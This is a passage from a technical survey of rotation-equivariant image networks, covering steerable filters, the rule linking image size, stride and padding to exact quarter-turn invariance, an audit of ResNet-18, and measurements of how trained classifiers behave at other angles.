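Turning the filter therefore gives a new mixture of the same terms. With ℓ = 1 and a turn of 45°, the mixture is 0.71 of each term. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) traces this work from the p4 networks, through circular filters of this kind in 2017, to Weiler and Cesa, who added reflections and so covered the full group of rotations, reflections and shifts.

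Weiler and Cesa state in general which filters k are allowed. Let the matrices ρ_in(g) and ρ_out(g) describe how the channels at one point mix when g acts on the layer's input and output. The layer is equivariant if

k(gx) = ρ_out(g) · k(x) · ρ_in(g)⁻¹ for every g in the group and every point x.

If the input and output are both plain grey pictures, the transformations don't mix channels and the condition becomes k(gx) = k(x). For the group of all rotations, the filter must then look the same in every direction, like a set of rings around its centre. Such a filter responds equally to horizontal and vertical edges, so these networks include channels that record orientation. Weiler and Cesa solve the condition for O(2) and all its subgroups.

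All of this assumes a picture on a continuous plane, where a point turned by 45° is still a point of the picture. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) states this assumption and leaves the effects of the pixel grid to its experiments. The software evaluates the formula only at grid points, which can lose some of the filter's shape. For example, the term cos(4φ) equals 1 at all four direct neighbours of the centre, which lie at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. At those points it looks like a constant ring, which no turn should change, but after a turn of 45° it equals −1 at all four.

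Weiler and Cesa avoid this by dropping terms that repeat too many times for the size of their ring. They still describe the result as approximate, since only D4 and its subgroups are exact symmetries of a square pixel grid. Luu and colleagues compared the two ways of making 45° copies in a network with eight orientations, and found a relative equivariance error of 0.24 with interpolated filter weights and 0.16 with steerable filters. Steerable filters reduce the error but do not certify invariance at 45°.

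### How designs from 2026 state their guarantees

Luu and colleagues state their scope most explicitly, limiting every claim of exactness to groups with one, two or four rotations. In *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a network that locates objects in images with many colour bands. Their abstract refers to "arbitrary in-plane rotations", but the default group is C4. "Fully" appears to mean that every component is equivariant, unlike in earlier detectors, rather than that the network is equivariant to every angle. They also note exceptions. One component picks the best-matching of several prototypes, and if two match equally well, the choice depends on the order in which the software stores them, so turning the image could change which one is picked.

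Other designs apply the idea to transformers, networks in which each position computes a weighted mean of the features at other positions. The weights, called attention, come from dot products between feature vectors. Standard image transformers also add a fixed vector marking each position's location, which ties the features to one orientation of the picture. *REViT* (Zaheer, Holston and Park, 2026) leaves these vectors out and computes the features with group convolutions. The proof then adds that a turn moves two positions together and rearranges both feature vectors in the same way, so their dot product and the attention weight stay the same.

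Comparing all pairs of positions takes a lot of computation for large pictures. *REViT-v2* (Zaheer, Moon and Park, 2026) compares only positions within the same small window, and its proof includes the window condition listed above. Square windows meet this condition for quarter turns and flips if the window size divides the width of the feature map.

Both papers report an equivariance error, the mean absolute difference between the features of a transformed picture and the transformed features of the original. The group p8 has eight rotations, in steps of 45°.

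| Design and group | After the first stage | Before the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| REViT, p4 (rotated digits) | 0 | 0.000015 |
| REViT, p4m (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 0.000017 |
| REViT, p8 (rotated digits) | 0.0013 | 0.018 |
| REViT-v2, p4 (ImageNet) | 0.00014 | 0.0022 |
| REViT-v2, p4m (ImageNet) | 0.0013 | 0.00008 |
| REViT-v2, p8 (ImageNet) | 0.0015 | 0.0001 |

The REViT figures fit the theory. For p4 and p4m, the first stage is exact and the later error is small enough to come from rounding, while p8 has an error from the first stage.

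The REViT-v2 figures are harder to interpret. The proof implies zero error for p4, but the p4 network ends with a larger error than the p8 network, which cannot be exact. Zaheer and colleagues attribute the p8 error to interpolation and do not explain the p4 and p4m errors. The first stage is a likelier cause of these than the windows, since it already shows an error for both and contains two convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time. The 7-pixel windows are probably not the cause, because they fit the feature maps if each later stage halves the maps' width. The errors are also hard to compare across rows, because the measure doesn't adjust for the size of the features.

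The REViT-v2 test used a network with random weights. This is a reasonable way to test a design, because the proof covers any weights and an untrained network can't have learned invariance from data. It is weaker evidence about the trained network, whose largest version labels 80.9% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. If the conditions hold, both networks are exactly equivariant apart from rounding. If one of them fails, as the p4 error suggests, the size of the error depends on the weights, so the figures for random weights don't apply to the trained network. Those figures are also average differences between features, so they don't show whether any label changes. Running the trained network on all eight versions of a particular photograph would show whether its label changes.

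## How image size and subsampling break the built-in symmetry

Most image classifiers subsample their feature maps, meaning they shrink them, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. A layer subsamples by moving its window more than one pixel at a time, and the distance it moves is its stride. A stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height. At each position, the layer may apply a filter, as in a convolution, or pool the numbers in the window by taking their maximum or mean.

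Edixhoven and colleagues showed in 2023 that subsampling can cost a group-equivariant network its invariance to quarter turns, and that a single pixel of image width can decide the matter. The earlier example of one filter in four orientations is small enough to show how. Its 3 × 3 filter fitted into the 4 × 4 picture at four positions. With a stride of 2, only the upper left position remains, because a move of two pixels would take the window past the edge. The layer then computes one number per map:

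```
filter copy             0°   90°   180°   270°   maximum
original                4    3     1      2      4
after a quarter turn    1    1     2      3      3
```

The four filters are still exact rotated copies of each other, but the pooled result changes from 4 to 3 because the rotation moved the strongest response to the lower left, which the stride skips. On a 5 × 5 image, the same layer places a window in each corner. A quarter turn exchanges the four corners, so the maps keep the same numbers.

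### The size rule

Let i be the side of a square image, k the side of the window and s the stride, and count columns and rows from 0 at the upper left. The windows start at columns and rows 0, s, 2s and so on, as long as they fit.

A counterclockwise quarter turn moves the pixel in column x and row y to column y and row i − 1 − x. A window that starts at column a and row b covers columns a to a + k − 1. After the turn, those columns have become rows i − k − a to i − 1 − a. The window's starting point has therefore moved from (a, b) to

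(b, i − k − a).

The layer has a window there only if both numbers are multiples of s. The first is, because b was a starting row. The second is i − k minus a multiple of s, so it is a multiple of s exactly when i − k is. This gives the rule of Edixhoven and colleagues:

(i − k) mod s = 0,

where "mod s" means the remainder after dividing by s. If the rule holds, every window lands on another window, and the proof for a single group convolution carries over to the coarser grid. If it fails, i − k − a has the same nonzero remainder for every a, so every window lands off the grid, including those in the middle of the picture.

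With k = 3 and s = 2, sides of 7 and 8 pixels give windows in the same places, but only the first set survives:

```
side    windows start at    after reversal    rule
7       0, 2, 4             4, 2, 0           holds (7 − 3 = 4)
8       0, 2, 4             5, 3, 1           fails (8 − 3 = 5)
```

The stride breaks shift symmetry, regardless of what the layer computes inside its window. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories*, a 2025 paper on networks for physics, splits a strided layer into two steps: computing a result at every pixel, then discarding most of the results. The first step is equivariant to shifts, but the second is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of the stride. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example. Keeping the larger number of each successive pair in the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … gives 1, 3,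 5, and so on. If the sequence is moved by one place, the result is 2, 4, 6, and so on, which is not a shifted copy of the first result.

The size rule is also a condition on shifts. Rotating an image about its centre is the same as rotating it about a corner and then shifting it back into the frame. For the windows, that shift is i − k, the input size minus the window size, so they land back on the strided grid only if i − k is a multiple of the stride s. Meeting this condition does not make a network invariant to other shifts, such as a shift of one pixel.

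### Padding, mirrors and the diagonal

A border of p pixels on every side widens the picture to i + 2p, so the rule becomes

(i + 2p − k) mod s = 0.

With a stride of 2, padding makes no difference, because 2p is even. The image side and the filter or window size must then be both odd or both even. With larger strides, padding can matter. For a 3 × 3 window with a stride of 3, a 9-pixel side leaves no remainder without padding (9 − 3 = 6), but it does with a one-pixel border (11 − 3 = 8). A single extra column on one side could remove the remainder, but it would violate the condition that padding be equal on all sides.

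Write m for i + 2p − k. The eight members of D4 move the start of a window as follows:

| Transformation | (a, b) moves to | Needs m to be a multiple of s |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (a, b) | No |
| Flip across the falling diagonal | (b, a) | No |
| Flip left to right | (m − a, b) | Yes |
| Flip top to bottom | (a, m − b) | Yes |
| Turn by 90° | (b, m − a) | Yes |
| Turn by 180° | (m − a, m − b) | Yes |
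| Turn by 270° | (m − b, a) | Yes |
| Flip across the rising diagonal | (m − b, m − a) | Yes |

A flip across the falling (main) diagonal, which runs from the upper left to the lower right, only exchanges rows and columns. Subsampling starts at the same positions in both, so this symmetry holds at every image size. With every other flip or rotation, subsampling starts from the opposite edge of the original image in at least one direction.

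A p4m network that breaks the rule therefore stays invariant to one flip but loses its other six guarantees. A p4 network loses all its guarantees, because p4 contains no flips. A test that uses only the surviving flip will not detect the fault.

A left-right flip reverses only the columns, so on a rectangular image only the width has to meet the divisibility condition. *SSR* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, assumes for its mirror-equivariant layers that any stride above 1 divides the padded width minus the filter width.

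### An audit of ResNet-18

ResNet-18, a widely used classifier with 18 layers of weights, usually takes images 224 pixels wide and subsamples five times. The table below is calculated from the rule and the network's standard layer sizes, and is not a published result. Where m is odd, the remainder is odd and the layer fails.

| Subsampling layer | k, s, p | Input 224: m | Output side | Input 225: m | Output side |
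|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7, 2, 3 | 223, fails | 112 | 224, passes | 113 |
| Max pooling | 3, 2, 1 | 111, fails | 56 | 112, passes | 57 |
| Start of stage 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 55, fails | 28 | 56, passes | 29 |
| Start of stage 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 27, fails | 14 | 28, passes | 15 |
| Start of stage 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 13, fails | 7 | 14, passes | 8 |

The last three stages also contain shortcuts, which use a 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2 and no padding to carry the maps past two convolutions. These shortcuts give the same values of m. Every other convolution has a stride of 1 and passes at any size.

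An image with a side of 224 pixels fails at the network's first layer. A single failure voids the guarantee, so a designer has to check every layer. For example, a side of 227 passes the first convolution (m = 226) but fails at the pooling layer, where the side has shrunk to 114.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, had reached the same sizes while studying why a detector missed clearly visible traffic lights in certain parts of the picture. They traced such blind spots to padding. When a strided layer's input has the wrong size, the windows reach the border of zeros at the top and left but not at the bottom and right. For networks with five layers like those above, they showed that the image's side must be 32a + 1 for a whole number a, such as 193, 225 or 257.

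They also retrained five ordinary classifiers on 225-pixel images. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in every case, with ResNet-18 going from 69.93% to 70.27%. Using a size that passes the rule therefore does not seem to reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average filter in most layers of ordinary trained classifiers is nearly symmetric under D4. In ResNets trained at 224 pixels, that symmetry drops sharply at the strided layers.

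In the 2020 experiment, the software supplied the extra pixel by adding one row and one column of constant values, on sides chosen at random. This works for training but not for a certificate, because padding a picture and then rotating it can give a different result from rotating it and then padding it. Cropping can cause the same problem. A common procedure resizes a photograph to 256 pixels and keeps the middle 224. Keeping 225 instead would remove 31 pixels, which cannot be split evenly between two sides, whereas resizing to 257 first leaves 16 to remove from each side.

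Other designs need other sizes. VGG, an older family of classifiers, shrinks its maps with 2 × 2 pooling and no padding, so it passes at 224 pixels and would fail at 225. The networks of Luu and colleagues use 2 × 2 pooling twice on pictures of 28 or 32 pixels and also pass, which is consistent with their claim of exactness. Cohen and Welling's networks for CIFAR-10 fail because, as *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) pointed out, they combine odd filters with strides on even-sized maps, which makes them only approximately equivariant. Odd filters in the strided convolutions of REViT-v2 could likewise explain the errors in its p4 network after the first stage.

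### Telling a picture from its own quarter turn

When the rule fails, the proof no longer applies, but a network might still behave almost symmetrically. Edixhoven and colleagues first tested this by training a p4 network to distinguish one particular picture from the same picture after a quarter turn, which an invariant network cannot do. The network had a single convolution (3 × 3 filter, stride 2, padding 1), followed by pooling over positions and orientations and a final layer with two outputs.

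On a 32-pixel picture, the network learned to separate the two perfectly, using a filter that gave nearly opposite responses to them. On a 33-pixel picture, the same design could not tell them apart. This matches the rule, since 32 + 2 − 3 is odd and 33 + 2 − 3 is even. The experiment used only one picture of each size, but one is enough to disprove invariance at 32 pixels, and the proof covers all pictures at 33.

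Classifiers are not normally trained for that purpose, so the next experiments used ordinary labels. The researchers converted a ResNet-18 to p4 convolutions, halved its number of channels to keep the parameter count about the same, and trained it for 90 epochs on 224-pixel photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They tracked the equivariance error during training.

The error after each stage first fell and then levelled off. When the researchers lowered the learning rate after 30 rounds, the error fell further in most stages, but in the last stage it rose steeply and settled above its value in the untrained network. Sensitivity to orientation helps the network with this task, because most photographs in ImageNet are upright and their orientation carries information about the label.

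Knowing an image's orientation does not help a network classify PatchCamelyon, a set of small microscope images of tissue, because the label records only whether there is tumour in the centre. On this dataset, a p4 version of ResNet-44 had an equivariance error of exactly zero up to the end of its first stage, where every stride is 1, and nonzero errors in later stages. According to the paper's figure caption and conclusions, the error in the final layer grew during training. The running text describes "a gradual decrease", presumably a slip for "increase", since the next sentences call the result a cause for concern.

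As with the REViT-v2 figures, larger features could account for some of the growth. The error also does not directly measure the effect on labels, so the accuracy figures are more informative.

### Accuracy on turned pictures

For each dataset, Edixhoven and colleagues trained an ordinary network, an approximate p4 network whose image size breaks the rule, and an exact p4 network whose image size satisfies it. For ResNet-44, which halves its feature maps twice, an image side of 32 pixels breaks the rule, while 33 would satisfy it. They tested each network on the original images and on all four quarter-turn rotations, averaging the results over the rotations. The exact network's accuracy was the same in both tests, as had been proved.

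| Dataset | Exact p4, either test | Approximate p4, as supplied | Approximate p4, four turns | Ordinary, as supplied | Ordinary, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 94.8% | 79.2% | 93.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet | 72.6% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Flowers102 | 86.7% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 68.8% |
| PatchCamelyon | 87.4% | 87.5% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 82.4% |

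The four-turn averages include the upright pictures, so they understate the loss. If the same trained networks produced both columns, the approximate network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 74% over the three actual turns, 21 points below its upright accuracy. On average, then, a turn changed the network's label from correct to incorrect for at least 21% of the test pictures. The corresponding loss in accuracy on ImageNet is about 17 points.

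On CIFAR-10, a p4 network given 32-pixel images still classifies rotated images far better than an ordinary network, but it has no invariance guarantee for any of them. You can't detect this fault from its accuracy on the standard test, which is higher than that of the exact network.

The differences are much smaller where the training data contain many orientations. Many flowers look similar from every side, and the approximate network lost only 3 points on them. On PatchCamelyon, the 0.7-point gap between the exact and approximate networks is about as large as the variation between training runs. The approximate network's equivariance error grew there but had little visible effect on its accuracy.

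Experiments with handwritten digits also included angles between the quarter turns. They used Cohen and Welling's small p4 network, which has one 2 × 2 pooling layer and satisfies the rule for images 28 pixels on a side, but not 27 or 29. The researchers blanked everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, so that the corners would not reveal the rotation.

After training on upright digits, the exact network was clearly more accurate on rotated ones than the two approximate networks, whose results also varied much more from run to run. All three beat the ordinary network. In a second test, the training digits were rotated by angles clustered around 45°, with a standard deviation of 20° or 40°. The exact network's accuracy was then almost the same at every angle, while the others did noticeably worse at angles that were rare in training. The exact network's symmetry is proven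 only for quarter turns, but it helps at other angles too, because training on a digit at one angle also trains the network for the angles 90°, 180° and 270° away.

On upright digits, the exact network instead did worst. Over 100 runs, it averaged 97.7%, compared with 98.5% and 98.4% for the approximate ones. This is probably because an exact network confuses sixes with nines, as described earlier. When digits were rotated by every angle in both training and testing, all three networks scored 96.9%.

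### A lost guarantee or a useful relaxation

Approximate networks lose the certificate of invariance, and the software gives no warning. On upright photographs, however, they were more accurate than exact networks by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, though on ImageNet the exact network was just as accurate. Edixhoven and colleagues see value in relaxing the symmetry this way, but they also ask whether the gain reflects better performance or the use of unknown biases in the data.

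More recent work bears on the question but does not repeat these experiments. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) builds a C4 version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier. The standard ConvNeXt subsamples with 4 × 4 windows moved by 4 pixels, then with 2 × 2 windows moved by 2. If the C4 version keeps these sizes, it satisfies the rule for 224-pixel images. After pooling over positions, it has four lists of features, one per orientation, and a quarter turn of the image only changes the order of the lists.

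The researchers compared two ways of using these lists. The invariant version first converts them into quantities that do not depend on the order. The other version passes them directly to a final layer with separate weights for each orientation, so invariance is no longer guaranteed. Trained from scratch on nine datasets, this second version was 4.97 points more accurate on average, but only 69% of its predictions stayed the same under quarter turns, barely more than the 66% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

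The gain depended on the kind of picture. It was 10.8 points on SUN397 (scenes such as rooms and landscapes), 8.4 on aircraft, 0.6 on PatchCamelyon and 0.3 on photographs of food. On CIFAR-100 it was 2.2 points, close to the 2.7 that Edixhoven and colleagues found with a different architecture. This pattern suggests that relaxed networks gain mostly by using a picture's orientation, so the gain should disappear when pictures arrive in arbitrary orientations.

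A relaxation in the final layer can also be undone after training. Hölzl and colleagues replaced the four sets of final weights in trained networks with their average. The resulting scores depend only on the sum of the four lists, which a quarter turn leaves unchanged, so the edited classifier is invariant if the earlier layers are equivariant. The edit lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on average for networks trained from scratch, and by 4.9 points for networks pretrained on ImageNet. Training the invariant version from the start is therefore better for anyone who knows in advance that they need the guarantee. No such edit exists for a network with the wrong image size, because the asymmetry enters at every strided layer and the later weights have adapted to it.

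### Repairs, and a grid that follows the picture

The simplest fix is to choose an image size that satisfies the rule at every layer, then retrain the network at that size. If the size is fixed, a designer can change the layers instead. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* replaced each strided convolution that broke the rule with a stride-1 convolution followed by max pooling. On an even-sized map, 2 × 2 pooling satisfies the rule. However, the stride-1 convolution computes about four times as many outputs. Blurring the maps before subsampling (anti-aliasing) reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

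Averaging the scores over all eight versions of a picture, as described earlier, also gives invariance to a network that fails the rule. A p4m network that fails it needs only four runs, one for each rotated version. This is because the network is still invariant to a flip across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and each mirrored version is that flip of one of the rotated versions.

Xu, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Group Equivariant Subsampling*, took a more general approach, in which the picture itself determines which pixels the layer keeps. For a stride of 2 in one dimension, their method finds the position of the largest feature and keeps the even positions if that position is even, or the odd ones if it is odd. Here is a made-up map of eight numbers and its mirror image:

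```
position     0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7     largest at     kept
original     1 5 2 0 3 1 0 0     1 (odd)        5 0 1 0
mirrored     0 0 1 3 0 2 5 1     6 (even)       0 1 0 5
```

The second result is the first one reversed, so the layer is equivariant to the flip. An ordinary layer that always keeps the even positions would return different numbers, 1 2 3 0 for the original and 0 1 0 5 for the mirror image.

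The general proof follows the same steps. When a transformation moves the picture, it also moves the largest feature and therefore the chosen grid. The layer keeps the same numbers, in transformed positions. Xu and colleagues prove this for any discrete group, including p4 and p4m. Their result also covers one-pixel shifts, which no choice of image size can handle.

Another exact method, coset pooling, combines numbers that lie a fixed distance apart across the whole map. In *RotaTouille* (2025), a paper on networks for closed outlines, coset pooling is exact for every shift along the outline. Its drawback is that it mixes distant points, whereas ordinary strided pooling combines neighbours.

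The proof for the moving grid assumes that there is a single largest feature. If several tie, Xu and colleagues choose among them at random, which preserves the symmetry only on average over the random choices. Ties caused by a symmetry of the picture are harmless for a classifier with an invariant output, because each choice keeps the same numbers. But when different parts of a picture tie by accident, the choice can change the label. Xu and colleagues make ties rare by smoothing the features before and after measuring their size, but a certificate for all images could not rely on ties being rare. As with canonicalisation, a small change to the picture can also move the largest feature and abruptly switch the grid.

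They trained several autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. The training pictures showed simple shapes that were always in the upper left quarter and were rotated by less than 90°. A p4 autoencoder with the new subsampling also reconstructed shapes well in other places and orientations, but one with p4 convolutions and ordinary strides did not. The two also produced the compressed code differently, so subsampling may not account for the whole difference in their results.

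The extra computation is negligible in theory, but in Xu and colleagues' implementation, an autoencoder with the shift-only version took 30 minutes to train, compared with 16 for an ordinary one. They left classification to future work, and two years later Edixhoven and colleagues wrote that the method's effect on classifiers had still not been investigated.

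## How trained classifiers behave at other angles

A group-equivariant network that meets the size rule is exactly invariant to quarter turns and flips. No network design guarantees the same for a 45° turn of every picture, because an interpolated rotation changes pixel values as well as moving them.

### Why exactness stops at quarter turns

The following argument is derived here from the interpolation formula and is not a published result. It shows that nearly every classifier that keeps its label when any picture is turned by 45° must give all pictures the same label. It assumes pictures with an even number of pixels per side, bilinear interpolation, and zeros outside the frame.

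The smallest case has four pixels, a and b in the top row and c and d below them. When the image is turned 45° counterclockwise, the upper right pixel takes its value from the point (0.71, 0), which is halfway between b and d and 0.21 of a pixel beyond them. If pixels fade out at the edge, the new value is 0.79 · (b + d)/2, and the other three pixels dim in the same way. An all-white picture has a brightness of 0.79 after one turn, 0.10 after ten and 0.01 after twenty.

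For a larger picture, imagine a dome of light whose value at distance r from the centre is K − r². Choose K large enough to keep the dome positive at every pixel and just beyond the edge. If a point lies fractions u and v of the way between pixels, bilinear interpolation overestimates r² there by

g = u(1−u) + v(1−v).

A turn therefore lowers the dome by at least g at each pixel, and by more where zeros enter from outside. The loss g is zero only if the point lands on a pixel. With an even side, pixel coordinates are odd multiples of ½, while a 45° turn produces coordinates (x ± y)/√2, which are either zero or irrational. No point lands on a pixel, so the smallest value of g, δ, is above zero, and each turn multiplies the dome by at most 1 − δ/K. Any picture fits under a bright enough copy of the dome. Because interpolation weights are never negative, the picture stays under that copy when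 both are turned, so repeated turns fade every picture to blank.

Suppose a 45° turn never changes the label a classifier gives a picture. The label then stays the same after a hundred or a thousand turns, when the picture is almost blank. If all nearly blank pictures have the same label as the blank one, every picture has that label. This condition holds whenever the scores are continuous and one class scores clearly highest on the blank picture.

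Each assumption matters:

- With an odd side, the centre pixel never changes. A classifier that uses only that pixel is invariant to every interpolated rotation, though useless.
- A network that first stretches each picture to full contrast may treat nearly blank pictures very differently from one another.
- Rounding to 256 brightness levels after each turn can stop the fading early.
- If the software fills the corners by reflecting the picture, no light leaks out, and repeated turns should produce an even grey instead of a blank.

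The fading is also slow. Modeled as diffusion, it would take roughly 300 turns to halve the brightness of a 28-pixel picture. The argument rules out a guarantee for every picture, but it doesn't show that turning a particular picture once changes its label.

Narrowing the guarantee to a smaller range of angles doesn't help. If a classifier kept its label on every picture for turns between −10° and 10°, it would also keep that label through repeated 10° turns, which fade a picture in the same way. A useful guarantee at other angles therefore has to cover particular pictures, each turned once from its stored version.

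### Measuring an approximate symmetry

Researchers measure how close a trained network comes to invariance in several ways. One is the equivariance error. Unlike Zaheer and colleagues, Rahman and Yeh (2025), in *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-Aliasing*, adjust it for the size of the features. For features H(x) that should not change under the group G, their error is

error(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ ‖H(g·x) − H(x)‖² / ‖H(x)‖², summed over all g in G.

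Label agreement is closer to what a certificate promises. At angle θ, it is the share of images x for which

label(R_θ x) = label(x),

where R_θ x is the image turned by θ. Many studies report accuracy on turned pictures instead, which Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, describe as an indirect measure of invariance. Accuracy can stay constant while some labels become right and others wrong.

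A result in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) connects scores to labels. Let m be an image's margin, the gap between its two highest scores, and let Δ be the list of changes in its scores after a turn. If the label changes, then

m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The label can change only if the fall in the leading score and the rise in another add up to at least the margin m. Two changes a and b add up to at most √2 · √(a² + b²), so the label can't change if the change in scores, Δ, has a norm below m/√2. With a margin of 2, for example, that limit is about 1.41. This is a proof for one image at one angle, but measuring Δ requires running the network on the rotated image, which gives the label anyway. Certifying a range of angles requires an upper limit on ‖Δ‖ that holds for all of them.

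The Lie derivative measures how fast the output changes as the turn begins. For a classifier's scores s, it is

Ls(x) = d/dθ s(R_θ x), evaluated at θ = 0.

For feature maps, one rotates the output back before taking the derivative. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) average ‖Ls(x)‖² over images and divide by the number of outputs to get the local equivariance error.

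In the nine-pixel example, the brightness of the white pixel f at angle θ was cos θ · (1 − sin θ), which has a slope of −1 per radian at zero. This slope predicts a brightness of 0.48 at 30°, where the true value is 0.43. A clockwise turn also dims the pixel, so its brightness has a kink at zero. Automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute slopes, would report the slope on only one side of the kink.

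Gruver and colleagues prove that if the Lie derivatives for a group such as SO(2) are zero everywhere on the domain, the function is equivariant to the whole group. The proof combines many tiny rotations into a large one, which works for ideal images but not for interpolated ones. A small average Lie derivative over test images guarantees even less, since a label can change a few degrees away from a point where the derivative is zero.

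### Aliasing as a source of error

Gruver and colleagues traced much of the error to aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for a pattern. For example, a wave that completes five cycles across eight pixels has the same values at those pixels as a wave with three cycles. If the five-cycle wave moves slightly to the right, the three-cycle wave moves to the left. Later layers receive only the pixel values, so they respond to a movement in the wrong direction.

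For small shifts along one axis at speed v, the squared error from aliasing is

(2π)² · v² · Σ Hₙ² · (alias(n) − n)²,

where Hₙ is the strength of the wave with n cycles and alias(n) is the number of cycles it appears to have, negative if it moves backwards. A wave that fits the grid contributes nothing. In the example, the last factor is (−3 − 5)² = 64.

Subsampling causes aliasing because it makes the grid coarser. Nonlinear functions also cause it. For example, replacing negative numbers with zero puts sharp corners in a smooth wave, and those corners contain frequencies too high for the grid to represent. Exact quarter turns avoid the problem, but other rotations and fractional shifts sample the wave at new points, where the error appears. A test that uses only whole-pixel shifts therefore misses aliasing from the nonlinear functions.

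The Lie derivative of a whole network is a sum with one term per layer. Each term is the error that the layer introduces, multiplied by the amount that later layers amplify or dampen it. On 100 ImageNet images, subsampling and nonlinear functions contributed much of the shift error in convolutional networks. In image transformers, the first layer, which cuts the picture into patches, contributed the most. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale.

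### Symmetry learned from data

In the same study, Gruver and colleagues compared 410 pretrained classifiers, all from 2022 or earlier. More accurate models tended to have smaller equivariance errors under both shifts and rotations. The study found no significant difference between convolutional networks and transformers of equal accuracy, although only convolutional networks have shift symmetry built into their design. After training, transformers were often more equivariant than convolutional networks.

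Larger models, more data and better training reduced the shift error more than blurring the feature maps before subsampling did. One improved training method relied on blending pairs of photographs and pasting pieces of one into another, which has no obvious connection to equivariance. The finished models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one kind of augmentation.

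To test learned rotation symmetry directly, the researchers took a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of photographs and trained it further on handwritten digits at all angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, half as many as Cohen and Welling's p4 network. The best network with built-in symmetry in their comparison, one of Weiler and Cesa's, misclassified 0.68%. The transformer's accuracy over random angles suggests that it had learned a good deal of rotation symmetry, but does not guarantee anything about any one digit.

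Learned symmetry is also weaker on images outside the training data. Equivariance errors were larger on test photographs than on training photographs, and larger still on tissue and retina images. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers.

Li and Cheng (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance*, steer a general-purpose network towards symmetry by giving it rotated copies of each image alongside the original. On ImageNet, their C4 version raised accuracy on rotated images by 1.34 percentage points and reduced the equivariance error at quarter turns from 0.983 to 0.831, so most of the measured error remained. Li and Cheng do not claim a certificate, and they warn that a network can also have a small equivariance error because it discards useful information.

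### How often labels change in recent models

*When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compares large pretrained models for tissue images with general-purpose ones under all eight transformations in D4. On TCGA-UT, a collection of tumour images, the predicted class differed among the eight versions of an image for 9.9% of images with the tissue models and 33.9% with the general-purpose ones. These figures combine flips with quarter turns, so they don't give a separate rate for flips.

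The tissue models changed fewer labels than the general models because their margins were larger. Their features were only slightly more symmetric. On a scale where 1 means that all eight versions of an image have the same features, the tissue models averaged 0.953 and the general models 0.942. For individual images, this score was barely better than chance at predicting whether the label would change. A network with D4 symmetry built in scored about 0.999, so the scale does detect invariance.

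Equivariance error is hard to interpret alone. Two classifiers can have the same error but very different label agreement, depending on how many images lie near a decision boundary.

Other recent papers measure scores or features, not labels. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) tests five programs that score how well a caption fits a picture. Flipping the pictures top to bottom raised the scores by about 6% to 8%, and rotating them 10° in either direction shifted the scores by about 4% to 6%. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares features from four image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the one in Qwen2.5-VL). In all four, the features of a rotated image became less similar to those of the original as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2. A classifier built on these features might still keep its labels if its margins were large enough.

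### Networks with 24-member groups

Building in more orientations is one way to handle finer angles. Rahman and Yeh used two groups with 24 members each. C24 has rotations in steps of 15°, and D24, in their notation, has twelve rotations in steps of 30° and twelve reflections. Because so many orientations require a lot of computation, they also studied how to discard some of them partway through the network.

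Keeping every second orientation can cause aliasing, just as keeping every second pixel can. If the responses alternate between high and low around the circle, the remaining ones are all high or all low. Before discarding any responses, Rahman and Yeh remove such fast variations with a filter chosen to balance equivariance and smoothness. For plain rotation groups, it reduces to the standard low-pass filter of signal processing. They prove that, after filtering, the discarded responses can be reconstructed exactly from the remaining ones. This guarantee applies to the responses inside a layer, not to the label the classifier gives a rotated image.

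The researchers tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, leaving out the ambiguous 2, 4 and 9. The table gives accuracy over the whole orbit, sampled every 10°. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without the filter and the second with it. The spacings are calculated from the group sizes and the researchers' rule for choosing which members to keep.

| Group, share kept | Spacing of rotations | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
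|---|---|---|---|
| C24, all | 15° | 83.5% | 37.1% |
| C24, half | 30° | 81.1%, 83.6% | 41.0%, 42.8% |
| C24, a third | 45° | 79.1%, 81.7% | 37.7%, 38.8% |
| C24, a quarter | 60° | 50.5%, 52.2% | 28.7%, 30.9% |
| D24, all | 30° | 85.0% | 38.7% |
| D24, half | 60° | 56.6%, 57.5% | 33.1%, 32.7% |
| D24, a third | 90° | 83.2%, 84.5% | 36.7%, 42.0% |
| D24, a quarter | 120° | 48.2%, 50.1% | 29.2%, 30.2% |

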